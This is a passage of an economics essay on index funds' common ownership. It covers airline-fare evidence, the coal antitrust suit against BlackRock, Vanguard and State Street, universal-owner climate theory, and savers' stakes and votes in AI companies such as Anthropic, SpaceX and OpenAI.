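| 0.5 | $54.29 | 45.7 | $1,567 | $1,045 |
| 1 | $60.00 | 40.0 | $1,600 | $800 |

As the weight rises from 0 to 1, the companies gain $178 and customers lose $622. The $444 difference is value lost because some sales no longer happen. Each company produces less because its managers treat the rival's lost revenue as a cost, and they can do this without meeting or agreeing on a price.

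Lower production can also reduce pollution that harms people outside the market. If each unit does more than about $33 of damage, cutting sales from 53.3 units to 40 prevents more than $444 of damage, which outweighs the $444 loss from weaker competition. People as a whole would then be better off, although customers would pay more and shareholders would collect the extra profit. A tax of $20 per unit would reduce sales by the same amount without common ownership and raise $800 for the public.

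### Measuring the overlap

The weight depends on who owns each company and how much influence each owner has. A common method assumes that shareholders influence managers in proportion to their shares. It multiplies each shareholder's stake in company A by their stake in company B, adds up the results, and divides the total by the sum of the squared stakes in A.

Suppose an index fund manager holds 20 percent of both companies, each company's founder holds 20 percent of that company alone, and thousands of small investors own the rest. The small investors' stakes are so tiny that their squares barely count. The weight that A's managers put on B's profit is then

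w = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.5

The founder wants A to ignore B's profit, the fund manager wants A to treat it as its own, and the managers settle halfway, which leads to a price of $54.29.

If the founders sold their shares to small investors, the formula would give a weight of 1 and a price of $60, though the fund manager would still own only a fifth of each company. That is hard to believe, since other people would hold 80 percent of the votes. Another flaw, which Azar and Vives (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, is that the formula doesn't give full control to someone with 51 percent of the shares. They prefer the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a shareholder's votes would decide an election.

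Competition authorities usually measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of sales and adding the results. Two equal companies score 50² + 50², or 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. To account for common ownership, economists add a term for each company's interest in each rival, which is the two companies' market shares multiplied by each other and by the weight. For two equal companies, these terms add 5,000 times the weight, so the score is 7,500 when the weight is 0.5 and 10,000, the same as a monopoly's, when the weight is 1.

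In simple models like this one, the modified score also predicts the markup. Dividing the score by 10,000 and then by the elasticity of demand gives the average markup as a fraction of the price. With a weight of 0.5, the score is 7,500 and the elasticity is about 1.19, so the markup is 0.75/1.19, or 63 percent of the price. But the score combines ownership with market shares, which change for many reasons besides ownership.

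### The dispute over airline fares

The best-known evidence comes from US airlines. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) treats each route as a separate market and compares changes in ownership with changes in fares on the same route. This comparison is possible because airlines fly different routes, so when an investor buys into one airline, the overlap in ownership between competitors rises on some routes and not on others.

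"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership," a 2018 paper on US airlines, estimates that common ownership increased market concentration by more than ten times the amount that American merger guidelines then presumed likely to enhance market power, which was 200 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in an already concentrated market. It also estimates that fares on the average route were about 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been with separate owners. The industry's average net profit margin in 2015 was 4 percent, so even a 3 percent increase in fares would matter to an airline.

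Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose. Growing demand would have increased them, so the fall doesn't fit the explanation that investors simply bought airline shares when they expected more people to fly.

Azar and colleagues also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large asset manager. Airline shares were a small part of both firms' portfolios, so the deal is very unlikely to have been motivated by expected changes in fares, but it increased the overlap in airlines' shareholders more on some routes than on others. Estimates based on this difference suggest that common ownership as a whole may raise fares by 10 to 12 percent. The acquisition itself raised them by only about half a percent on average, or $1.50 on a $300 ticket.

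Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, suspected that market shares were responsible for these results. If an airline leaves a route, for example, the remaining airlines have larger market shares and can charge more, whoever owns them. Dennis and colleagues therefore recalculated the concentration measure with made-up ownership data but real market shares, and it was still strongly correlated with fares. The correlation disappeared when they used real ownership data and made-up market shares instead.

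In *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu dispute Dennis and colleagues' claim that this test keeps market shares fixed. They argue that the substitute measure is strongly negatively correlated with the real market shares because the data do not cover every airline on every route in every period. If so, the test can't tell the effect of ownership from the effect of market shares.

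Other parts of the challenge don't depend on that test. At least one major airline was operating in bankruptcy in half the quarters between 2001 and 2014. Azar and colleagues had assumed that shareholders of bankrupt airlines kept all their control and their claims on profit. When Dennis and colleagues assumed that shareholders lost either, the correlation became much weaker. It was no longer statistically significant when they assumed that shareholders exert control by threatening to sell, or in other ways that don't depend on votes. They also found that institutions reported inconsistently which shares they could vote.

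### Owning the other industries too

Early airline studies counted only overlap among airlines, but an index fund also owns hotels, banks and supermarkets. Azar and Vives argue that owning these other companies gives the fund a reason to favor lower fares. When airlines carry more passengers at lower fares, the prices of other industries' products rise relative to the price of flights, which raises the real value of those industries' profits. A fund that owns the whole market receives part of that gain.

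In their model, a company in a small industry sets its markup according to roughly this formula:

markup = [s + (1 − s)r − m]/θ

Here s is the company's market share, r is the weight it puts on its rivals' profits, m is the weight it puts on profits in other industries, and θ measures how readily customers switch between the products of different industries. Suppose five airlines each have a fifth of the market and θ is 3. With no common ownership, the markup is 6.7 percent of the price. If investors own several airlines and nothing else, and r is 0.5, the markup rises to 20 percent. If they own companies in every industry and both weights are 0.5, it falls to 3.3 percent.

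So a fund that owned every company could want lower fares than someone who owned a single airline. But the model assumes that employers can't hold wages down. In reality, a fund that owned every large employer might gain from lower wages across the economy, which would hurt workers even if prices fell.

Azar and Vives returned to the airline data and found that fares rose with common ownership among airlines and fell with common ownership between airlines and other industries. The net effect was higher fares on some routes and lower fares on others. Common ownership by the Big Three was associated with lower fares overall, and common ownership by other shareholders with higher ones. A separate test using mergers of financial institutions supported the contrast between common ownership within the airline industry and across industries.

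This fits a defense that Barbara Novick of BlackRock made in 2019, that index funds "own the whole market and do not benefit from lessened competition". The evidence for that defense is not very strong, though, because the two kinds of overlap tend to rise together, which makes their effects harder to separate, and the negative association for the Big Three was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Common ownership may well raise some fares, but the airline research doesn't establish that index funds are the cause.

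### How owners could affect prices

BlackRock doesn't set air fares, so the theory holds only if its interests somehow affect the decisions of the people who do. Azar and Vives cite a survey by Martin Schmalz that concludes that common owners influence companies, and lists private talks, votes, threats to sell, executive pay, shared directors and disclosure as ways they can do so. They also cite Nathan Shekita's collection of thirty cases in which common owners affected what companies did. These cases show that influence is possible, but not how often it raises prices.

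Shareholders who own competing companies could weaken competition through executive pay, without anyone mentioning prices. A chief executive whose bonus depends heavily on the company's own profit has a strong reason to cut costs and take customers from rivals. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer and co-authors reported in 2023 that in industries with more common ownership, executives' wealth depended less on their own company's performance. Heath and colleagues also found that index funds weaken the link between pay and performance.

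Common owners might also raise prices by doing nothing. Azar and colleagues suggest that managers may prefer a "quiet life" to a price war, and compete hard only if an owner insists. A hedge fund with a large stake in one airline might insist. If index funds replace it and don't, fares could stay high without any investor discussing them. This explanation fits the Big Three, which spend very little on individual companies. Azar and colleagues also found that the largest shareholders and long-term shareholders accounted for their results, as one would expect if influential owners mattered.

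In 2016 Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl proposed limiting common ownership by having investors hold either less than 1 percent of an industry or shares in only one company per industry. Posner later proposed forbidding common owners to communicate with managers, but that would do little if the problem is that these owners don't demand competition.

Limiting investors to one company per industry would remove their reason to soften competition within it, while preserving their interest in other industries. But savers would take on more risk, since someone whose fund held only one airline would lose much more if that airline failed. Dennis and colleagues consider the added risk too great to justify preventing an effect they think the evidence doesn't support.

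### The coal case

In November 2024, eleven states led by Texas, later joined by two more, sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street for allegedly pressing coal companies to produce less. The case involves both effects of considering a whole portfolio, because burning less coal reduces pollution but a smaller supply can raise coal prices. The states say the managers acted in the name of the climate while profiting from higher prices, which consumers paid through their electricity bills.

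In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let most of the case proceed. The three managers together owned about 25 to 34 percent of each of seven coal companies and held smaller stakes in two others. According to the states, the companies' output fell by 18 to 19 percent between 2019 and 2022 while market prices rose by 21 to 25 percent.

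American antitrust law forbids buying or holding shares if this is likely to reduce competition substantially. People who buy shares only as an investment are exempt, but the court held that they can lose this exemption if they use their votes or other influence to reduce competition. The court also found enough circumstantial evidence of an agreement for the case to continue, such as BlackRock and Vanguard joining a climate initiative on the same day. It said a climate motive would not excuse the managers, because antitrust law "does not yield to the prevailing social policy of the day". The judge had to assume at this stage that the states' factual claims were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the managers did what the states allege.

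The figures on coal output depend heavily on the starting year. National Review's *Collateral Damage for the Coal Industry?*, an opinion piece critical of the suit, says output at the companies rose 6 percent from 2020 to 2022. Both figures could be correct, because demand for coal collapsed in the first year of the pandemic. Neither shows how much coal the companies would have produced with different shareholders. S&P Global (2025) reports that broader economic and logistical forces seem to have constrained production.

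The suit could also hurt the coal industry it is meant to defend. The states have asked the court to make the managers sell shares if necessary. The three managers own nearly a third of several coal companies, according to S&P Global, and a forced sale on that scale could severely depress share prices.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. According to *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.*, an entry in the Climate Litigation Database, it agreed to pay $29.5 million and accept restrictions on its American funds for five years. The restrictions bar it from urging companies to take particular steps to cut carbon emissions, or threatening to sell shares to influence them. Vanguard also promised to make reasonable efforts to offer savers a choice of voting policy. The settlement gives savers somewhat more say over votes but prevents Vanguard from asking for lower emissions, even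 if most savers want that.

BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case, and in March 2026 they asked for a ruling in their favor on part of it. In the dispute over damages that followed, the states said that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages on behalf of indirect purchasers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026). Indirect purchasers here are people who didn't buy coal themselves but paid for electricity made from it.

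BlackRock and State Street replied in May that too many markets separate their investments from a household's electricity bill, according to MLex's *BlackRock, State Street file reply for judgment against US states' antitrust claims* (2026). NTD's *Vanguard, World's 2nd Largest Fund Manager, Settles Coal Lawsuit With States* reports that a trial could come in 2028.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) that the remaining managers have a strong case because cheaper renewable energy better explains coal's decline. Even if the states won, the result would be little evidence that index funds raise prices in other industries. Investors in coal might have wanted lower output either to raise profits or to limit climate change, and few other industries have climate campaigns that give investors the second reason.

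### The case for universal owners

Robert Monks and Nell Minow, who advised shareholders on corporate governance, popularized the term "universal owner" in the 1990s. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), arguing that large pension funds depend on the health of the whole economy and so have a financial interest in matters such as education and pollution. The law professor Madison Condon later applied the idea to index funds and climate change.

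The argument is that an investor who owns the whole market also owns many of the businesses that pollution harms. If a coal company's emissions earn it $1 billion but cost other listed companies $1.5 billion, a fund with 1 percent of every company gains $10 million and loses $15 million, so it should want the emissions to stop. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023) quotes Condon's conclusion that "a portfolio-wide owner should be motivated to curtail those externalities at the source."

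Selling the coal company's shares wouldn't help such a fund, because the damage to its other holdings would continue. An index fund has to keep the shares anyway, and its savers may not need the money for decades. The Big Three also have enough votes to influence directors.

The theory only requires savers to want a good pension. Unlike Hart and Zingales's proposal, it doesn't depend on their being generous or agreeing about ethics. It could also be compatible with the strict American rules that make pension plans pursue only financial benefits, since cutting emissions would protect returns. Universal owners invest in many countries, so they might act when governments are deadlocked or can't agree with each other.

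Large investors have found this persuasive. The Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor group backed by the United Nations, said in a 2011 report that universal owners had a financial interest in reducing environmental damage. The head of Japan's government pension fund said in 2017 that the fund's returns depended mainly on the whole market, and that it would hire social and environmental experts to try to improve those returns. Tallarita cites a survey of 861 finance academics, professionals and officials in which 48 percent named institutional investors among the three most important forces for cutting companies' carbon emissions.

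### When the owner gains and people lose

A universal owner opposes a harmful practice only when the practice lowers the total value of its portfolio. Suppose a practice earns one listed company $1 billion and costs society $3 billion. Listed companies bear $0.6 billion of that cost, and households, small businesses and governments bear the rest. A fund that owns 1 percent of every listed company gains $10 million and loses $6 million, so it wants the practice to continue even though society as a whole loses $2 billion.

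The outcome depends on how much of the harm reaches listed companies, as the table shows.

| Part of the $3 billion harm that falls on listed companies | Net effect on listed companies | Universal owner's preference | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 billion (20%) | +$0.4 billion | continue | −$2 billion |
| $1 billion (33%) | none | indifferent | −$2 billion |
| $1.8 billion (60%) | −$0.8 billion | stop | −$2 billion |

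If a fifth of the harm falls on listed companies, a universal owner opposes only practices whose total harm is more than five times the profit. A universal owner is still better than someone who owns only the company responsible, who would approve any profitable practice however much it harmed others.

The same test applies to prices. In the two-company example, the rise from $46.67 to $60 earns the companies $178 and costs customers $622. A universal owner would oppose it only if listed companies bore more than about 29 percent of the customers' loss. Such an owner would therefore have more reason to oppose high prices for steel, which companies buy, than high prices for baby formula, which parents buy. (Azar and Vives's model adds the less direct gains to other industries when prices fall.)

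Savers can lose from a practice that raises the value of their fund. In a country of 100 million people, the $3 billion practice would cost each person $24 if the $2.4 billion of harm outside listed companies fell on everyone equally. Shareholders would gain $0.4 billion in total. If stock were divided as it is among American households, excluding pensions, people in the bottom half would gain an average of 9 cents from their shares, and people in the next 40 percent about $1.16. The next 9 percent would gain about $16, which is still less than their $24 loss. Only the top 1 percent, with a $200 gain from their shares, would come out ahead on average.

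### How much climate damage a fund notices

Tallarita, a legal scholar who shares the universal owners' concern about climate change, set out to measure how much they could do about it. One difficulty is that index funds can influence only some polluters. Many polluters are private companies or belong to governments, and others have a dominant shareholder who can ignore the funds.

Tallarita examined the 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad global stock index. Insiders own more than 5 percent of the shares in two thirds of these companies. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, insiders own more than 20 percent in 94 percent of them. The Big Three might still win a vote against an insider with a 5 percent stake, but they would find it hard to outvote one with a much larger stake.

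Index funds also invest mostly in rich countries, which are less vulnerable to climate change. Tallarita traced where companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds earn their revenue. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 percent of the world's people and produce 15 percent of its output, but accounted for 8 percent of that revenue. A drought that ruins millions of small farmers in India might barely affect these funds.

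Much of the damage will also come far in the future. Tallarita imagines a measure that would benefit the world economy by $1 trillion in 2150, and an index fund that owns 1 percent of that economy. The fund's part of the benefit would be $10 billion. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, within the 1 to 3 percent range most experts recommend for climate damage, the fund would pay up to $809 million for the measure in 2023. At 7 percent, closer to the return investors expect from stocks, it would pay less than $2 million.

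Tallarita acknowledges there is little evidence about the discount rate investors apply to climate projects. They might accept a lower return from a project that pays off mainly when the rest of the economy does badly, much as people accept a poor average return from insurance. But even a rate of 4 percent would reduce the $809 million to about $69 million.

The interests of funds run by the same manager can also conflict, even though the manager owes a duty to each. Suppose a measure would cost oil companies $10 billion and benefit the rest of the market by $15 billion. It would help a fund that holds the whole market but hurt one that specializes in energy. Tallarita estimated that, under plausible assumptions, many of the Big Three index funds with the twenty largest stakes in ExxonMobil would lose money from a measure that hurt oil companies but helped the market as a whole.

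Tallarita concludes that universal ownership will do very little about climate change, and might even do harm if voters stop supporting regulation because they think investors are dealing with the problem. The financial columnist Matt Levine objected that BlackRock would probably do something even if politicians didn't. Tallarita agrees that governments have been too slow, but thinks this is a poor reason to overestimate what index funds will do.

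### Investors and carbon emissions

Some evidence suggests that large index fund managers have reduced companies' carbon emissions. In *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (2021), José Azar and three co-authors found that the Big Three (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) concentrated their private talks on large, high-emitting companies in which they held significant stakes. Companies in which the Big Three owned more shares later emitted less carbon, and this association grew stronger as the managers made public commitments on environmental issues.

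Universal-owner theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the managers caused the reductions or that they acted to protect their portfolios. Investors may want a company to cut emissions because they expect a carbon tax. Tallarita points out that this motive is ordinary concern for the value of a single company, and depends on governments being likely to act. The managers may also have been trying to please clients who cared about the climate.

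A company can lower its own emissions without lowering global emissions. If an oil company sells a field to a private buyer that pumps just as much, the seller's emissions fall but global emissions stay the same.

### What became of the climate alliances

Investors who would benefit from pressing companies formed alliances to share the cost. Climate Action 100+, the coalition involved in the ExxonMobil vote, organized joint pressure on large polluters. Members of another group, Net Zero Asset Managers, promised to work toward net zero emissions by 2050 across the assets they managed. Eighteen of the twenty largest American managers eventually joined this second group, according to the NYU Stern Center.

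Vanguard left Net Zero Asset Managers in 2022, and BlackRock left in January 2025. The group then suspended its work and relaunched on February 26, 2026, the day of Vanguard's settlement, without its 2050 commitment or any of the leading American managers. Under the settlement, Vanguard also agreed to leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, which had promoted universal ownership in its 2011 report.

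The managers also changed their votes. BlackRock backed more than 40 percent of environmental and social shareholder resolutions in 2021 but under 2 percent in 2025. That year it still opposed 124 directors at companies that lagged on climate reporting, but asking a company to report its emissions is much less demanding than asking it to reduce them.

Republican officials had been attacking the managers' climate policies since the start of the Biden administration, well before the coal suit. Steven Maze Rothstein of Ceres, a nonprofit that promotes sustainable business, told Inside Climate News in 2025 that the suit and letters from officials had "a chilling effect" on what investors were saying.

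Climate change was no less costly to a broad portfolio after this, but managers had more to lose by acting on it, and their financial interest in the whole market wasn't strong enough to outweigh that.

Without alliances, pressure on individual companies may achieve little. In the two-company example, if A's owners make it produce 10 fewer units and B's managers care only about their own profit, B produces 5 more, which offsets half of the reduction. Similarly, the states in the coal case say that private producers in Wyoming's Powder River Basin increased their output as listed companies cut theirs. Investors could limit this by pressing every listed producer at once, but the court treated signs of such coordination as evidence of an illegal agreement, and investors still couldn't press the private producers.

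## Savers' stakes and votes in leading AI companies

Anyone with an S&P 500 fund owns part of Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. The voting power attached to that stake depends on each company's share structure. At several leading AI companies, a founder or a special body can outvote all index funds and pension funds combined.

### Widely held and founder-controlled companies

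Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon give each share one vote, and nobody owns a controlling stake in any of them. The Big Three index fund managers together own roughly a fifth each of Microsoft and Nvidia and slightly less of Amazon. Pension funds hold much of their stock through the same managers, and the stakes they vote themselves are small. Even Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest investors, owned only about 1.35 percent of Microsoft in mid-2025.

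Alphabet has three kinds of shares. Class A shares have one vote, Class B shares, most of which belong to the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have ten, and Class C shares have none. Page and Brin therefore have slightly more than half the votes with roughly a tenth of the stock. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes with less than 15 percent of the shares. If one-vote shares carry 40 percent of a company's votes and the Big Three index fund managers own a fifth of those shares, they together have only 8 percent of the votes.

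*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Savers haven't necessarily lost money as a result. In Ritter's data going back to 1980, technology companies with several share classes did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks in the three years after listing, while those with one class did 2.4 points worse. This may be because founders of promising companies find it easier to insist on keeping control.

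### Anthropic's trust and founder share

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public on November 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, describes five classes of stock:

- Class T is a single share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board.
- Class F is a single share held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors.
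- Class A, the stock sold to the public, has one vote per share.
- Class N has no vote except where the law requires one. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold most of it.
- Class E gives employees a vote on a few limited matters.

Only Class A and Class N shares carry a claim on profits. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general shareholder vote elects three. Class A shares together have 49.9 percent of the general vote, however many exist. An index fund manager with a tenth of the Class A shares would have about 5 percent of the vote for three directors and no vote for the other four.

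The founders' majority has some limits. Lichtenberg explains that if most of them can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes. Index funds could then help decide the result. The special share also disappears if the company that holds it goes 90 days with fewer than three founders in it. But the founders can give away almost all their other stock without losing control.

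The trust doesn't answer to savers either. Its trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic says they hold no equity and don't share in its profits. The one check on their power over the board is that, for one of the trust's four board seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice and let employees decide, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore thinks that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, though he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders leave (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

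Anthropic also has a link to human needs that doesn't depend on who owns its shares. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In principle, those people include insurance claims processors whose jobs Claude could do, even if they have no savings. But under Delaware law only shareholders with large enough stakes can sue to enforce this balance, so the claims processors would have to rely on the directors and on the trustees who choose most of them.

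### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and went public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives each Class A share one vote and each Class B share ten. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board.

Before the listing, Musk had 85.1 percent of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). investingLive (2026) reports that this came from 12.3 percent of the Class A shares and 93.6 percent of the Class B shares. If *a* is the fraction of all votes that Class A carried, then

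0.123*a* + 0.936(1 − *a*) = 0.851

which makes *a* about 0.105. Class A shareholders other than Musk therefore had only about 9 percent of the votes.

A group of fund overseers objected to this arrangement before the listing. Only Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and they wrote in a letter that he would therefore have to vote for his own removal (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. In October 2025, it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. Just after the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26 percent of the business and Microsoft about 27 percent, but OpenAI has since raised more money from other investors. Most savers have a stake in OpenAI only through listed companies that own some of it.

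The table compares the companies. Percentages for the Big Three are approximate.

| Company | Who controls the board | Stake of large index investors | Their votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Nvidia | no single owner | Big Three: about 20% | about 20% |
| Amazon | no single owner | Big Three: slightly under 20% | slightly under 20% |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | Big Three: about 20% of Class A | under 10% |
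| Meta | Zuckerberg | Big Three: about 20% of one-vote shares | under 10% |
| Anthropic | trust (four seats), founders (three seats) | Nasdaq-100 funds: under 1% from December 21 | none for four seats, under 1% for three |
| SpaceX | Musk | Nasdaq-100 funds: about 0.5% | well under 0.5% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | indirect, mainly through Microsoft | none |

The Anthropic and SpaceX rows cover only funds that track the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Funds that track broader indexes can also own the shares.

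Nasdaq-100 funds are expected to buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic stock, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), or more than $12 billion, according to a JPMorgan forecast cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic was worth just under $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading, so these purchases would amount to between a third and two thirds of 1 percent of the company.

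Quartz (2026) reports that SpaceX makes up about 1.3 percent of the index. Funds with $800 billion would hold about $10 billion of SpaceX at that weight, or half a percent of a company worth $2 trillion.

### Owning Anthropic through Amazon and Google

Index fund savers have a larger stake in Anthropic through other companies. Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic at the listing and Google held 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If index funds own a fifth of Amazon and a fifth of Alphabet, their investors indirectly own 5.6 percent of Anthropic. That is at least eight times the share that Nasdaq-100 funds would buy directly under the estimates above.

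Savers gained from this long before the public could buy Anthropic's shares. At the offer price, Amazon and Google had a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion, a fifth of which is $52 billion. Like other gains in share values, this one went mostly to people with large portfolios.

This indirect stake carries no votes because Amazon and Google hold Class N stock. Even a shareholder revolt at Amazon wouldn't give savers a vote on Anthropic's directors. Amazon's interests also differ from those of an ordinary Anthropic shareholder, because it rents computing capacity to Anthropic, takes a fee for selling access to Claude and sells competing models. If Anthropic paid more for computing, Amazon would benefit as a supplier but lose as a shareholder.

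### Why savers often arrive late

In 2025, a critic disputed the idea that people could live off index funds in an AI economy, arguing that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. One reply was that the same rules also shut out AI systems and so would mainly enrich the people allowed to invest.

Private American companies usually raise money under rules that limit sales mostly to accredited investors. A person qualifies with an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years, or $300,000 with a spouse, or with a net worth above $1 million, not counting their main home. Some financial licenses also count. SEC staff estimated that 18.5 percent of American households met the financial tests in 2022. Accredited investors still need a company willing to sell them shares, and a company raising billions can choose to sell to only a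 few large investors.

The rules are meant to protect people from losing money on companies that publish little about their finances. They also keep most people from investing in the most successful companies while those companies are growing fastest. The next table shows Anthropic's valuation over time and is based mainly on KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*.

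| Date | Sale of shares | Valuation | Some of the lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Series E | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
| September 2025 | Series F | $183 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity |
| February 2026 | Series G | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue |
| May 2026 | Series H | $965 billion | Altimeter, Sequoia |
| November 2026 | public offering | about $1.5 trillion | open to the public |

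Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between the first and last rows. Early investors gained less than that per share because the company issued new shares in that period. They also took the risk that it would fail, as many startups do.

Some savers took part in the private rounds through institutions such as Fidelity, which manages mutual funds and retirement accounts, and GIC, which invests for the government of Singapore. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, whose design owed much to Drucker, joined the September 2025 round. But a large fund usually puts only a small part of its money into any one private company. A worker with $50,000 in a fund that had 0.5 percent of its assets in Anthropic would have a stake of $250.

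In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of assets such as proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to value. Large investors can pay experts to examine a company's technology, but small investors can't, and publishing the details might help competitors. The company may therefore get a better price from a few large investors than from the public.

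AI could make private companies easier to value or small investors' money cheaper to pool. Trammell expects these improvements to work against the forces that keep companies private, but thinks the rich will probably still earn higher returns.

### How soon index funds buy

After a company lists, an index fund usually has to wait until the company joins its index to buy its shares. Several index providers shortened that wait in 2026. According to World Advisors, a large new company can now enter the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and the Russell 1000 and the CRSP US Total Market Index after five. These providers also relaxed or dropped their rules on the minimum proportion of a company's shares that must be available to trade.

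The S&P 500 kept its stricter rules. A company must have been listed for twelve months, report a profit and have at least 10 percent of its shares available to the public. That makes SpaceX ineligible until at least June 2027. Terzo (2026) points out in *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)* that Anthropic must also wait at least a year.

The difference affects many savers. Exchange-traded funds that follow the S&P 500 hold $3.2 trillion, compared with $600 billion in the largest Nasdaq-100 funds, according to Traders Union's *SpaceX IPO pushes index providers to reassess inclusion rules*. A worker whose retirement plan offers only an S&P 500 fund could wait more than a year for a direct stake in Anthropic, while someone with a total-market fund might get one within a week or two.

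Savers can lose money when index funds buy a company's shares early. Traders Union reports that fast-tracked companies have historically beaten similar stocks by 5 percentage points before joining an index, then lost more than half of that gain within two weeks. If a share rises from $100 to $105 and falls back to $102, savers in an index fund that bought at $105 lose nearly 3 percent on that purchase, while the investors who sold to the fund keep the $3 difference. Waiting a year avoids this early rush, but savers miss any lasting gains during that year.

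Savers can also buy new shares themselves. SpaceX planned to set aside 30 percent of its public offering for individual investors, an unusually large part, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) covered up to about 55.6 million shares for individual investors in the European Union at no more than $162 each, for a total of up to about $9 billion.

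The listings have therefore removed the legal barrier for two of the three companies named in the 2025 objection. Anyone with an ordinary brokerage account can now buy shares in Anthropic or in SpaceX, which includes xAI. OpenAI is still closed to most direct investors, though Parekh expects it to list next.

The objection still has some force, because savers couldn't invest directly while these companies' values grew fastest. Being allowed to buy shares also does little for households with no money to invest. The listings also increased savers' financial stake in the companies much more than their voting power.

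### Private companies in retirement plans

The US government is trying to give savers access to companies before they go public. The law generally allows a 401(k) plan to hold private investments as part of a larger fund. But employers have mostly avoided these investments because workers can sue over high fees or poor choices, and because private assets are hard to value and to sell quickly.

In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Labor Department to make it easier for 401(k) plans to include private assets. The department withdrew a 2021 statement that had discouraged private equity in these plans. In March 2026 it proposed a rule that would give employers more legal protection if they carefully compared an investment's fees, performance, ease of sale and other features.

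Such a change might give workers only a tiny stake in AI companies. Suppose a worker has $100,000 in a retirement fund that puts 10 percent of its money in private companies, and 3 percent of that $10,000 goes to OpenAI. The worker then has $300 in OpenAI. If the private investments cost 1.5 percentage points more per year than an index fund, the worker pays an extra $150 a year on the full $10,000. The other private investments may earn enough to justify the extra cost, but they may also be companies that better-informed investors turned down.

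Private investments wouldn't give workers much more say either. The fund's manager would hold the shares and any votes attached to them, and would probably have fewer votes than the founders and early investors.

### Votes on AI proposals

Shareholders have filed proposals asking AI companies for information about their technology. Votes on these proposals are usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority. In December 2024, a proposal that Microsoft report on how it obtains data to train AI received about 36 percent support. If the Big Three cast 27.5 percent of the votes, as they do at a typical large company, and all opposed the proposal, about half of the remaining votes supported it. With the Big Three's support, it would have received almost 64 percent. Apple's shareholders rejected a similar proposal in February 2025.

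Some large investors of public and pension money have supported shareholder proposals more than the Big Three usually do. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and Legal & General, a British manager of pension money, backed a 2024 proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI, which received 37.5 percent of the vote. Before Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, the Norwegian fund said it would support a proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. That proposal bears on who can buy Microsoft's cloud and AI services, though it wasn't specifically about AI.

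Proposals about AI's effects on society usually count as social proposals. In 2025, BlackRock rarely supported social proposals and Vanguard supported none. BlackRock could still support an AI proposal, but the two managers are unlikely to support such proposals broadly. Savers who chose Vanguard's Wealth-Focused policy would probably also oppose most of them.

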